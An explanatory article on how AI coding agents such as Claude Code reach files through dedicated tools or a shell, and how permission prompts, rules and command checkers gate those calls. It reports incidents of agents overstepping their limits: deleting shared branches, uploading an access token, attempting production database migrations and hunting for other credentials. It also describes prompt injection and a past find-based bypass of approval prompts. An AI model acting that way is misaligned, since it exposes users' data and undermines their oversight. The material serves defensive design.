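# File-search and file-read tools versus shell commands in AI coding agents: approval prompts and security

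## How coding agents reach files, and why they stop to ask

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a software project. It finds, reads and edits the relevant files and runs the tests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Both can run on a developer's own computer, alongside the developer's other files, including passwords, private keys and unrelated work.

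A coding agent can reach a project's files through dedicated file tools or through a shell tool. Each file tool does one job, such as finding files by name, searching their contents or reading a single file. A shell tool runs commands like those a developer types at a terminal, so it can read files and do almost anything else the computer can do. Claude Code has both kinds of tool. Which one the agent uses affects how often it has to stop for a person's approval, and how much damage it can do when it does not stop.

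### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, offers the model tools, checks each request and carries it out. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's agent, which is much the same in every coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

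Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a user asking Claude Code to fix the failing tests for one file. The model calls the shell tool to run the test suite, and three tests fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model ends with a short message to the user.

The model can read files, edit them and run commands only through the harness, which can inspect each call before it runs. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model works from next, including anything a stranger wrote into a file or a web page.

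### A path or a line of text

Some tools let a model request a wider range of actions than others. Anthropic publishes the inputs that each of Claude Code's tools accepts. The file-reading tool takes a path, with optional numbers for where to start and how much to return. The file-finding tool takes a name pattern and, optionally, a folder. The content-search tool takes a search pattern, a place to look and a fixed set of options, such as ignoring capitalization. Whatever the model enters in these fields, it is still requesting a read or a search.

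The shell tool's main field, `command`, is a free-form string. It can hold anything the shell language can express, including a call to one program, several calls joined together, a loop, and a script for another program to run.

Suppose the model needs the project's README file. In Claude Code, it can call the file-reading tool with the path `README.md`. In Bolin's sample from Codex, it sends `cat README.md` through the shell tool, using the standard Unix command that prints a file. The model gets the same contents either way, but the harness has to check different things. For a path, it mainly has to check whether the file is inside the working directory, which is the project folder plus any folders the user has added. Before it can judge a shell command, it has to work out what the command would do. Shell is a full programming language, and even a short command can start almost any program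 on the machine.

### Permission prompts

When the harness does not automatically allow a call, it can show a permission prompt, which pauses the call and asks the user to approve or refuse it. In a typical example from Anthropic, Claude Code shows the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`, then asks whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve it and any later commands that begin the same way, switch to a mode that asks less, or refuse. The command deserves a closer look than the description, because the description is an input field that the model fills in.

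Refusing a tool call blocks that call but doesn't necessarily stop the agent from pursuing the same plan. In Claude Code, a user can add a comment when refusing, which the harness passes to the model as the reason, and the model continues working. If the user gives no comment, the agent normally stops until the user sends another message. In software that other developers build on the same harness, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

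Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists which of Claude Code's tools require permission in Manual mode, in which the harness prompts the user for approval. The file-reading tool and the two search tools require permission only for paths outside the working directory. The editing and writing tools require permission. The shell tool does too, except for a built-in set of commands that the harness recognises as read-only.

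In the test-fixing example, if the user has saved no rules beforehand, the two file reads need no approval, but the edit and both test runs each produce a prompt. The user is interrupted three times for a small repair, or twice if they answer the first test-run prompt with "don't ask again".

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive sessions in recent versions start in auto mode, where a model reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Users who choose Manual mode still get approval prompts, and the harness must still determine which calls need review.

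### Permission rules and their order

A permission rule stores a decision so that the harness doesn't have to ask the user for it again. Claude Code has three kinds: allow rules let matching calls run without approval, ask rules force a prompt, and deny rules block the call. A rule can cover a whole tool or only calls that match a pattern, such as shell commands that begin with `npm test` or reads of files in a given folder. Users can write rules by hand, and a team can keep a shared set in the project's repository. Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command also creates a rule, which applies to later sessions in the same repository. The equivalent approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

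According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies every command that begins with `aws`, the tool for controlling Amazon's cloud services, but allows the one `aws` command that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing. An ask rule likewise overrides a narrower allow rule. This order can be inconvenient for users who want to exempt one harmless command from a broad ban, but it means that nobody can override a deny rule by writing a careless or overly broad allow rule.

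A deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the list of tools given to the model, while a deny rule with a pattern keeps the tool available and blocks only matching calls.

The harness enforces all of this, and the model cannot override it. Users can also write instructions in plain language, either in a request or in a file of standing project notes called `CLAUDE.md`. A line such as "never push to the main branch" will influence what the model attempts, but not what the harness permits. The difference matters most when something has misled the model, because the rule against a forbidden call still applies even if some text persuades the model to try it. However, the rule has to recognise the call, which is harder for a shell command than for a path because the same action can be written as a command in many ways.

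### Why an agent might do harm

Approval is supposed to catch dangerous actions. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave four reasons why an agent might take one.

The agent may be overeager. It understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, although the deletion looks at least partly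 like a misunderstanding.

The second reason on the list is an honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far an action reaches, mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for its own. In a similar case from the log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name without being sure it belonged to that user.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. This is possible because the loop passes the planted text to the model along with the legitimate content.

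Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning here that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

These dangers have different origins, but each reaches the harness as a tool call that it can run or block. Anthropic says the same of its own defence, which blocks the action whatever caused it. Calls that change nothing also need watching, because a read can expose a secret or bring in injected text. In another case from the log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Those searches altered nothing, but Anthropic still counts the behaviour as something to block, because the tokens might have been meant for other work.

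Prompting for everything is a poor remedy, however. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue," in which people who repeatedly click "approve" gradually stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Each prompt for a harmless call leaves them less attentive to prompts for dangerous ones.

### Three older ideas from computer security

Computer scientists had to decide how much access to give a program that acts for a person long before language models existed, and three of their ideas fit coding agents closely.

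The principle of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when nobody is malicious. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. The survey's glossary defines an early relative of the permission prompt, the "prescript." This is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which allows for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

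A program has ambient authority when it can use all of its user's access because that user started it, regardless of what the task requires. Ordinary shell commands work this way. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Suppose a user asks an agent where the project defines its login function, and the model sends a shell command that searches the project folder for the word "login". The search only needs permission to read that folder. But the harness runs the command as a new process under the user's account, and unless something restricts that process, it can access everything the account can. The operating system would also allow a command to delete the user's photographs, because the account has permission to delete them. A call to a dedicated search tool can't request a deletion because the tool has no parameter for one.

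The last of the three, the confused deputy, is the subject of Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

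Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. He preferred to solve this with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would hand over a token for the output file, and could not hand over one for a file they had no right to change. Having the compiler check file names would not have worked well, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate.

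An agent under prompt injection is in a similar position. It has the user's authority while reading text from other people, and nothing in the resulting tool call shows whose instructions it carries out. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from the security company Semgrep, makes the same comparison and also recommends capabilities.

Hardy's story also applies to dedicated file tools. The harness is an ordinary program running under the user's account, so the operating system would let its file-reading tool open anything the user can open. Only the harness's own checks keep the tool inside the project. Like the compiler at Tymshare, the tool has wide access and takes file names from someone else. Its advantage over a shell is that the harness has much less to check.

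Asking for approval of every call would wear the user out, but if a harness never asked, an overeager or misled model could do anything the user's account allows. Designers therefore have to decide which calls can safely run without asking. One approach is to provide dedicated file tools that can only find or read files in permitted places. Another is to use a command checker, which tries to identify shell commands that change nothing by examining their text. Other designs let a much wider range of commands run, either within limits that the operating system enforces or after a second model approves them.

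## The case for dedicated file tools

When an agent uses a shell, the harness has to check whether to allow each command as it arrives. Dedicated file tools let the harness's developers make most of these decisions beforehand. Each tool does only one job, whatever inputs the model gives it, so developers who are content for the agent to read anything in the project can approve all such reads in advance.

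The worst a model can do with a read-only tool is read something it shouldn't, whatever led it to make the call. That can still expose a secret, but a shell offers many more ways to do damage. Read-only tools also mean fewer approval prompts for the user, and the remaining prompts are for calls that change something or reach outside the project.

Anthropic relies on the same reasoning in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions. Calls to a fixed list of tools that can't modify anything, including file reads, text search, file-name search and code navigation, skip the review. Shell commands go to the reviewing model. When it enters auto mode, Claude Code drops any broad shell approvals the user has written, such as a rule that allows any command or any Python script, because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage skip the review.

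### Glob, Grep and Read

Claude Code's tools for finding and reading files are Glob, Grep and Read. Since April 2026, Anthropic has supplied Glob and Grep by default only on Windows and in sessions without a shell. The software company Tessl hosts a copy of Anthropic's definitions of these tools, which list their fields.

| Tool | Required field | Optional fields |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Glob | `pattern` | `path` |
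| Grep | `pattern` | `path`, `glob`, `type`, `output_mode`, `head_limit`, `offset`, `multiline`, and switches for ignoring capitals, line numbers and surrounding lines |
| Read | `file_path` | `offset`, `limit` |

Glob finds files by name. For example, the pattern `src/**/*.ts` matches every TypeScript file at any depth under `src`. According to Anthropic, the tool sorts its results by modification time and returns at most 100 files. If more files match, it flags the list as incomplete, and the model can try a narrower pattern.

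Grep searches the contents of files using ripgrep, an open-source search program. It has three output modes. The default, `files_with_matches`, returns only the paths of files that contain the pattern. `content` returns the matching lines with file names and line numbers, and `count` returns the number of matches in each file and a total. The model can restrict a search to certain file names with `glob` or to one programming language with `type`. A pattern must match within a single line unless the model sets `multiline`.

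Read returns the contents of one file with line numbers. By default, each call returns at most 25,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. If a file exceeds that limit, the model gets the first page and a notice of how much it has received, and can fetch the rest in pages with `offset` and `limit`. Requesting a whole file larger than 256 KB returns an error that recommends reading a portion or searching with Grep. Recent versions add an `allow_large` field that lets one call return a whole large text file if the model has room for it. Read also handles images, PDFs and Jupyter notebooks, which mix code with its saved output.

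Grep and Glob treat ignored files differently. Most projects have a `.gitignore` file, which lists what the version-control system Git should leave out, typically build output, downloaded libraries and local settings. Grep skips the files on that list, while Glob includes them unless the user changes a setting. An agent can therefore find a file with Glob that a project-wide Grep skipped.

Listing a file in `.gitignore` doesn't protect it, because Grep will still search it if the model gives its path directly. To block the tools' access to a file, the user needs a deny rule for reading it.

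### Where the harness asks

The three tools prompt only for paths outside the working directory. Anthropic treats starting the agent in a folder, or adding the folder later, as permission to read its contents. The user has given no such permission for other folders, such as another client's project, even though the tool would do the same thing there.

The harness first checks whether a Glob or Grep call needs the user's approval, and only then whether the path exists, so a prompt about a folder does not mean the folder exists. Users who do not want these prompts can turn on a setting that makes the file tools refuse paths outside the working directory in every permission mode.

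A path's text doesn't always show where it leads, because a link inside the project can point outside it. Network locations need a separate check because just looking one up can contact another computer. The harness therefore prompts the user for approval before these reads, even if a user rule allows all reads.

Edit and Write, the tools that change files, prompt for approval in Manual mode even inside the project. Their fields are as fixed as Read's. Edit takes a path, the old text and the new text, and Write takes a path and the full contents. Edit's definition limits the immediate effect of a call to one file, but the new text can be a program that the next test run may execute.

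The harness can still apply one rule to edits as a class if the user has another way to check them. In auto mode, for example, edits inside the project directory skip the reviewing model because, according to Anthropic, the user can review them through version control.

### Finding a timeout

Suppose a developer has started Claude Code in the folder `/home/maya/shop`, in Manual mode with Grep available, and asks where the project sets its request timeout. The model doesn't know which file to open, so it begins with a Grep call:

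```json
{
  "pattern": "timeout",
  "path": "/home/maya/shop/src",
  "type": "ts",
  "output_mode": "content",
  "-i": true,
  "-n": true
}
```

The harness checks `path` against the user's rules and finds no deny or ask rule that covers it. The folder lies inside the working directory, so the search runs without a prompt. The harness doesn't need to interpret `pattern`, because the tool only searches for whatever text the model puts there.

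The search returns nine lines. Most of them use a timeout that some other part of the code has defined, but line 42 of `src/http/client.ts` gives `REQUEST_TIMEOUT_MS` a value of 30,000. The model wants to see the surrounding code before it answers, and calls Read:

```json
{
  "file_path": "/home/maya/shop/src/http/client.ts",
  "offset": 30,
  "limit": 40
}
```

The harness applies the same test to `file_path`, and this call also runs without prompting the developer. The forty lines show that an environment variable can override the value. The model replies that the timeout is 30 seconds by default, names the file and line, and mentions the override.

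If `client.ts` had imported its timeout from a shared library in `/home/maya/common`, the next Read call would have used a path outside the working directory, and the harness would have prompted the developer for approval. If the developer had then wanted a longer timeout, the model would have called Edit, and the prompt would have been to approve one replacement in one file.

If a comment in `client.ts` contained planted instructions to delete the tests, the model would have to call another tool to follow them, and the harness would check that call separately.

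### Rules and records

Because each tool keeps its path in a known field, one rule can cover several tools. Claude Code applies a rule such as `Read(~/secrets/**)` to Read, Grep, Glob and the LSP tool, which looks up definitions and references in code. An `Edit` rule covers the tools that change files. A `Read` deny rule also blocks Edit and Write on the same path, so a user who wants to close off a folder doesn't have to think of every tool that might open it.

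These rules are not foolproof. Anthropic describes applying `Read` rules to tools like Grep and Glob as a "best-effort attempt". Users can also write the rules incorrectly, for example by assuming that a single slash at the start of a pattern means the top of the file system. In a user's personal settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` covers a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory and leaves the project's `secrets` folder open. Anyone who relies on such a rule should test it.

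Users can add their own checks as hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at set points, such as just before a tool call. A sample hook from Anthropic protects certain files from edits in about a dozen lines. It reads the `file_path` field from the call, and if the path contains `.env`, `package-lock.json` or `.git/`, it blocks the edit and gives the model the reason. This check is crude, since it would also block edits to a harmless `.env.example`, but it works because the path is in a known field. A script that had to find every file a shell command might change would be much longer and less reliable.

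Fixed fields also make a session easier to review. The log entry for a Read call records the file and, if the model asked for only part of it, the range of lines. A Grep entry records the pattern and where the model searched. Someone investigating a leaked password can filter on one field to list every Read of the file that held it.

The harness also uses such a record before it applies an edit. In Claude Code, older models can edit a file only if they have read it in the current conversation, and a partial first page doesn't count. According to Anthropic, newer models can skip this step if the Read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't need an approval prompt. Edit also requires the old text to match the file exactly, and to appear only once unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. These checks catch many edits based on an outdated or imagined version of the file.

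Claude Code also records a file as read when the model views it with one of a short list of simple shell commands, such as `cat` on a single file. It doesn't do so if the model pipes the output through a second command, because the harness then can't reliably determine what the model saw.

### Helpers without a shell

A coding agent can hand part of its work to a helper, which Anthropic calls a subagent. The helper is a separate run of a model with its own instructions and tools, and it returns a result to the main agent. Not every subtask needs every tool, so a developer can give a helper only search and read tools.

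Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives an example in which the user asks Claude to create a read-only "code-improver" that scans files and suggests improvements. Claude writes a definition file with the line `tools: Read, Grep, Glob`, so the subagent has no tool that edits files or runs commands. Because the definition lists Grep and Glob but not the shell, the subagent gets those two tools even on systems where the main agent lacks them.

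Claude Code runs helpers in the background by default while the main agent keeps working. If a helper makes a call that needs approval, the prompt interrupts the user in the main session. A helper that only searches and reads inside the project doesn't trigger these prompts, so a user can start several at once and leave them to work.

The user needs to check the helper's definition. A helper with no `tools` line inherits every tool available to helpers. Turning on persistent memory adds Write and Edit to the listed tools. A definition that removes only Write and Edit still leaves the helper with the shell, which can also write files.

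A helper without a shell can't run commands in response to instructions planted in a file it reads, but it can still pass on bad advice to a main agent that may have a shell. In auto mode, Anthropic's reviewing model examines everything the helper did before the result goes back. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, the harness adds a warning to the result.

### The same division at Zup

Zup Innovation, a Brazilian software company, made the same distinction when it built CodeGen, a coding agent that its programmers now use every day. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A server sends requests to the model and manages the agent loop, but every tool call runs on the developer's own machine, so a bad call affects real files.

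CodeGen's core tools are `read`, `edit` and `shell`. In its approval mode, a developer has to confirm each edit and each shell command, but reads need no confirmation. Pinto and colleagues exempt reads because they carry no risk of modifying the environment, and because a confirmation for every file would create "prohibitive friction in practice". The first reason follows from the definition of the read tool and is sound, but it doesn't address what a read might disclose.

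The paper lists no search tool among the core tools. If CodeGen's searches go through the shell, each one needs confirmation in approval mode, and the developer would have to answer at least one prompt for the timeout question in the earlier example. A read tool alone brings only part of the benefit, because an agent new to a project has to search for the relevant files before it can read them.

Zup's experience also supports narrow tools for reasons unrelated to approval prompts. Models that rewrite a whole file tend to cut it short or leave parts out, so the team limited `edit` to replacing one piece of text with another. Claude Code's Edit tool works the same way. Pinto and colleagues report, without measurements, that the team observed better tool descriptions, input fields and error messages improving the agent's reliability more consistently than changes to the prompt alone.

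The server records every tool call. The team uses these records to debug failed runs, study the agent's behavior and tool use, meet compliance requirements in regulated industries, and improve the tools. For example, if the model keeps filling in a field wrongly, the field's description may be unclear. Records from a free-text tool are less informative because there are no separate fields in which a mistake could show up.

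CodeGen has a weaker version of the read-before-edit check. Its standing instructions tell the model to read a file before editing it, but the edit tool doesn't verify that it has. The paper acknowledges that this depends on the model following the instructions. Zup could add this verification without changing the tools' inputs, since the server already records every read.

### What the design costs

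Developers have to write, document and repair each dedicated tool, whereas a project that already has a shell can search and read files with programs that other people maintain. A dedicated tool also adds a layer that can fail on its own. Anthropic lists several such faults that it has fixed in Claude Code. In earlier versions, Grep reported "No files found" when ripgrep had rejected the search pattern, even if the text was there. Its total in `count` mode covered only the files it had listed. Read could run out of memory on a file with one extremely long line.

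Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had similar trouble. On its user forum, PietroG reported in *Agent's Grep/Glob tools silently return zero results inside any Cursor-managed Worktree* that searches came back empty in extra working copies of a project. A reply confirmed the bug, announced two fixes, and recommended searching through the shell in the meantime. One fix gave each copy its own search index, and the other made the tools search the files directly when the index wasn't ready. Another report, *Agent Grep & Glob tools return empty for every query*, describes the same symptom on a Mac where ripgrep worked normally from the command line.

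An empty result is a bad way for a search tool to fail, because it looks the same as a search that found no matches. In the timeout example, the model might have told the developer that the project sets no timeout. An error message would at least have prompted the model to try something else.

Good tool definitions are also hard to write. Pinto and colleagues say that no established method exists for specifying tools for language models and that teams work by trial and error.

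Dedicated tools also cover only the cases their developers foresaw. Read can't list a folder, and it doesn't open spreadsheets, ZIP archives and other formats it treats as binary. For these, Anthropic has the model use a shell command or script instead. Edit rejects files in some older text encodings and also directs the model to the shell. An agent without a shell can still list files with Glob, but it has no tool for unpacking archives.

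Finally, the model can't join file tools together. Suppose the developer now wants a list of test files that mention a timeout but never use the project's simulated clock, `fakeClock`. A shell can do this in one line:

```
grep -rl timeout tests | xargs grep -L fakeClock
```

The first half lists the test files that contain "timeout". The vertical bar passes that list to the second half, which keeps only the files that don't contain "fakeClock". Grep, the dedicated tool, has no field for requesting files without a match, so the model has to search for each word separately and compare the two lists itself. This is easy with a dozen files, but with several hundred, both lists take up space in the model's context and it may overlook an entry. The shell command returns only the finished list.

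## The case for a shell with a command checker

An agent that can only find, read and edit files can't finish most coding tasks. It also has to run tests, build the project and use version control, which normally requires a shell. The harness therefore needs a way to check shell commands, whatever other tools it offers. A command checker can also let harmless shell searches run without a prompt. Glob and Grep then no longer spare the user any prompts, so the harness's developers can drop them.

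Public code, manuals and forum answers contain decades of examples of `grep` and `find`, the standard programs for searching and listing files, so models learn both in training, before they are used in any particular harness. These programs also need no tool definition, while a dedicated tool has input fields specific to one product that a developer has to describe to the model. Pinto and colleagues found no established method for describing such tools.

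One shell command can also do the work of several tool calls. After each round of calls, the harness has to send the results back and query the model again. The earlier search for test files without "fakeClock" takes one shell command but two calls to the Grep tool. The shell also reaches information that Glob, Grep and Read don't cover, such as a project's Git history. This line lists the last three commits that changed a file, then every line in the file that mentions a timeout:

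```
git log --oneline -3 -- src/http/client.ts && grep -ni timeout src/http/client.ts
```

Long-established programs also behave more predictably. When Cursor's search tools returned nothing in extra copies of a project, PietroG found that `grep` and `find` still worked in the shell on the same files. `grep` also returns different status codes for finding no match and for a failed search. A harness can use these codes to avoid the error in older versions of Claude Code's Grep tool, which reported a rejected search pattern as "No files found". According to Anthropic, Claude Code treats the "no match" code from `grep` as a valid result. Piping `grep` into another program weakens this protection, because the shell normally reports only the last program's status.

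### Claude Code moves its searches into the shell

Claude Code adopted much of this design in April 2026. Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* announced that the native macOS and Linux builds had replaced the Glob and Grep tools with `bfs` and `ugrep`, two bundled programs that the agent runs through Bash, Claude Code's shell tool. Anthropic said the change was for faster searches "without a separate tool round-trip", but the announcement gives no measurements.

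The model doesn't have to learn new names because it still writes `find` and `grep`, which run the included programs in Claude Code's shell. This also makes searches more predictable, since the versions of `find` and `grep` that come with macOS and Linux differ in some options.

At first, these builds silently ignored users' requests for Grep or Glob at startup. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) reports that naming either tool in `--tools`, a startup option that sets which tools a session has, now provides it.

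The default was still the same in November 2026. Anthropic leaves Glob and Grep out on macOS, Linux and WSL (which runs Linux inside Windows) but includes them on Windows itself. Users can restore both at startup with `--tools` or by naming either one in `--allowedTools`, but not with an allow rule in a settings file. Both tools also return when the user removes the shell from the session, since the agent would otherwise have no way to search. Code Mode, a feature in which the model writes code that calls tools, can also use both.

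The change affects anyone who monitors or restricts searches. On macOS and Linux, a search now reaches the user's permission rules and hooks as a shell command. A company whose hook logged each Grep call's pattern and folder now has to extract them from the command text. Code Mode creates the opposite problem, so Anthropic advises users who check searches with Bash rules or hooks to add checks for Glob and Grep too.

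Read remains a separate tool and handles images and PDFs, which `cat` can't usefully print. Claude Code therefore combines the two designs, with searches in the shell and dedicated tools for reading and editing. Some shell commands also count as reading a file before an edit, and the June release added single-file `grep` to them.

### How the checker reaches a decision

Suppose an agent wants to time the test suite, save the output and count the failures. It might write:

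```
time npm test > test.log; grep -c FAIL test.log
```

`time` measures how long the tests take, and `>` sends their output to a file. The command after the semicolon counts the lines in that file that contain "FAIL". Anthropic documents how Claude Code decides whether a command like this needs approval.

The checker splits the line wherever the shell would begin another command, such as at a semicolon, a vertical bar, `&&` or a line break. Here the parts are `time npm test > test.log` and `grep -c FAIL test.log`. The line can run without a prompt only if every part qualifies, so a harmful command can't skip the prompt by following a harmless one. Deny and ask rules apply if any part matches, even one nested inside another command or a loop.

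The checker then strips wrappers, which are programs that run another command in a particular way, such as `time`, which times it, and `nice`, which lowers its priority. This turns `time npm test` into `npm test`, so a rule for the test command also covers a timed run. Users can't add to the list of wrappers. The checker also ignores certain harmless settings at the start of a command, such as `NODE_ENV=test`. If a setting isn't on its safe list, allow rules no longer match the command, but deny and ask rules still do.

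Next, the checker compares each part with the user's rules. In a rule such as `Bash(npm test *)`, the asterisk stands for any text, and everything before it must match as written. `Bash(git log *)` covers only Git's history listing, while `Bash(git *)` covers every Git command. Because of the space before the asterisk, `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls src` but not `lsof`, an unrelated program that lists open files.

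A part that no rule covers can still run without a prompt if the checker recognises it as a read-only command. The built-in set covers programs that list or find files (`ls`, `find`), print them (`cat`, `head`, `tail`), search them (`grep`), compare them (`diff`) or report their size and other details (`wc`, `du`, `stat`). It also includes `cd`, `pwd`, `echo`, `which` and read-only `git` commands. Users can't edit the set, but they can write an ask or deny rule for any program in it. In the example, `grep -c FAIL test.log` qualifies because it only reads and counts.

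Claude Code checks redirections separately from the command itself. It treats `> test.log` as if the model had written that file directly, so it applies the user's rules for edits and checks whether the file is inside the working directory. An allow rule for `npm test` doesn't cover the output file. For input redirections, where a command takes its input from a file, the checker applies the rules for reads. Output sent to `/dev/null` is discarded, so it needs no check.

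Finally, a command that the checker can parse only in part never counts as read-only, so the user has to approve it. The checker also asks for approval of any command longer than 10,000 characters. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same default in their 1975 survey under the name "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless it has a positive reason to grant it.

In Manual mode, a user who has allowed `npm test` would therefore still get a prompt for the example because it writes to `test.log`, unless a rule for edits also covers that file. If a user chooses "don't ask again" for a line with several parts, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Approving `git status && npm test` this way saves a rule only for `npm test`, and that rule applies regardless of what comes before `npm test` in a line.

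### The timeout search again

The developer in `/home/maya/shop` who wanted to know the request timeout can get the same answer without the Grep tool. The model sends one shell command:

```
grep -rni timeout src --include='*.ts'
```

The options make `grep` search the whole folder, print line numbers and ignore capitalization. `--include` limits the search to TypeScript files. The checker finds a single command from the read-only set, with no redirection, and runs it without a prompt. The model gets the same nine lines as before, opens `client.ts` with Read and gives the same answer.

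For a question this simple, the two designs are about equal. Each takes one search and one read, and neither interrupts the developer. The shell is more useful when a question needs several searches combined, but the checker then has more to analyse. The fakeClock search uses `xargs`, a program that passes one command's output to another as arguments. Claude Code strips a plain `xargs` as it does other wrappers, so an allow rule for `grep` covers both halves of that search. If the model adds options to `xargs`, the rule covers only the first half.

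A shell search can also return far more text than the model needs. The Grep tool has a field that limits the number of results, and in the shell the model can do the same by piping the output to `head`. If it doesn't, Claude Code saves a long result to a file and gives the model the file's path and a preview.

Other commands get different treatment. The table shows what happens in Manual mode, inside the project, if the user has written no rules.

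| Command | Result | Reason |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `ls src` | Runs | `ls` only lists files, whatever options it has |
| `find src -name '*.test.ts'` | Runs | This form of `find` only lists matching files |
| `find build -type f -delete` | Prompts | The last option deletes every file it finds |
| `npm test` | Prompts | The project decides what this command runs |

The third command is a reasonable way to clear out old build files, and a developer may well want to run it. The checker only establishes that the command changes something, and the developer decides whether the deletion is wise.

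The test command is harder to judge from its text. With `npm test`, the package manager npm runs whatever script the project has defined under the name "test". That script usually runs tests, but it could also reset a database or upload a report. Approving the command for future sessions also approves later versions of the script, including any the agent has edited.

Auto mode has been the default for interactive sessions on every plan since 28 September 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Since 23 September, even read-only shell commands in that mode have had to wait for the reviewing model if it runs on a server. When the command checker approves a search, the user still sees no prompt, but the search no longer always runs immediately.

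### What else `find` can do

A command checker needs rules for which options make each program dangerous, because approving commands by program name alone would let through much more than searches. `find` can list files, but it can also delete them, write its results to a file, or run another program on every match. `sort` can overwrite a file, `sed` can edit one, and `git` can discard work as well as show a log.

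Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that, until version 2.1.113 of Claude Code was released on 17 April 2026, a general allow rule for `find` also approved the command's options for deleting files and running programs. A user who wrote such a rule had probably meant to allow only searches. The same release made deny rules apply to commands run through programs such as `sudo`, which runs another command with an administrator's access. Anthropic described both changes as hardening in its summary of that week's releases.

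Users who want a deletion to run without approval can allow one exact command, such as the `find build` line in the table. Claude Code doesn't offer this rule in its approval prompt, so users have to write it by hand. The rule doesn't work if the command contains an asterisk, because Claude Code then treats the rule as a pattern.

Claude Code's command checker also had a parsing error that could let untrusted commands bypass the approval prompt via `find`, according to stack.watch's *Claude Code v&lt;2.0.72 Bypass Confirmation Prompt via find Command* (2026). Version 2.0.72 fixed the error.

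A normally safe command can be dangerous because of the names of nearby files or the folder it runs in. The shell replaces an unquoted pattern such as `*.ts` with the names of matching files before the program starts, and the program can mistake an oddly named file for an option. `ls` has no dangerous options, so the checker lets `ls *.ts` run without a prompt, but it prompts for unquoted patterns with `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git`. It also prompts when a command moves to another folder and runs `git` there, because that folder can contain scripts that Git runs automatically.

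A command can also do harm without changing anything. Some forms of `ps`, which lists running programs, print each program's environment variables, and developers often keep passwords in those. Claude Code prompts for these forms but not for the ordinary `ps aux`. On Windows, it prompts when a read-only command names a folder on another computer, because opening that folder can send the user's login credentials to that computer.

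Anthropic is still adjusting which commands need approval. On 16 April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code stopped prompting for read-only commands with file patterns, such as `ls *.ts`, and for commands that start by moving into the project folder. Anthropic later tightened the checker. On 5 October it removed `pyright`, which checks Python code for type errors, from the read-only list and required approval for more forms of `ps`. On 6 November it also required approval for some uses of `which`, a program that normally reports where another program is installed.

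The checker has also been too strict. On 3 September, Anthropic withdrew a change that applied rules denying file reads to the words in shell commands. For a user who had denied reads in folders named `build`, Claude Code refused to run `npm run build`, which builds the project, in every mode. Another update made Claude Code start prompting for approval of read-only Git commands after a session had been running for a while, until a fix on 12 September.

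The need for these corrections is a drawback of the design. Dropping Glob and Grep saved Anthropic from maintaining two search tools, but the checker has to account for the options of every program on its list, and an update to one of those programs could add more. A mistake in the checker can interrupt the user unnecessarily or let through a command that should have required approval. Anthropic would have to do most of this work anyway, because the agent needs a shell to run tests, but relying on the shell for searches as well makes the checker's mistakes matter more often.

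### Rules that match text

Permission rules for the shell match the text of a command, but many different commands can run the same program, and better parsing doesn't remove this limit. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It points users to the sandbox for limits that don't depend on the command's text.

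Text matching is safer for granting permission than for withholding it. If an allow rule fails to match a harmless command, the user gets an unnecessary prompt. If a deny rule fails to match a command it was meant to stop, the user's other rules and the permission mode determine what happens. In Manual mode, the user usually gets a prompt and can still refuse, but a broad allow rule or a mode that skips prompts removes that chance.

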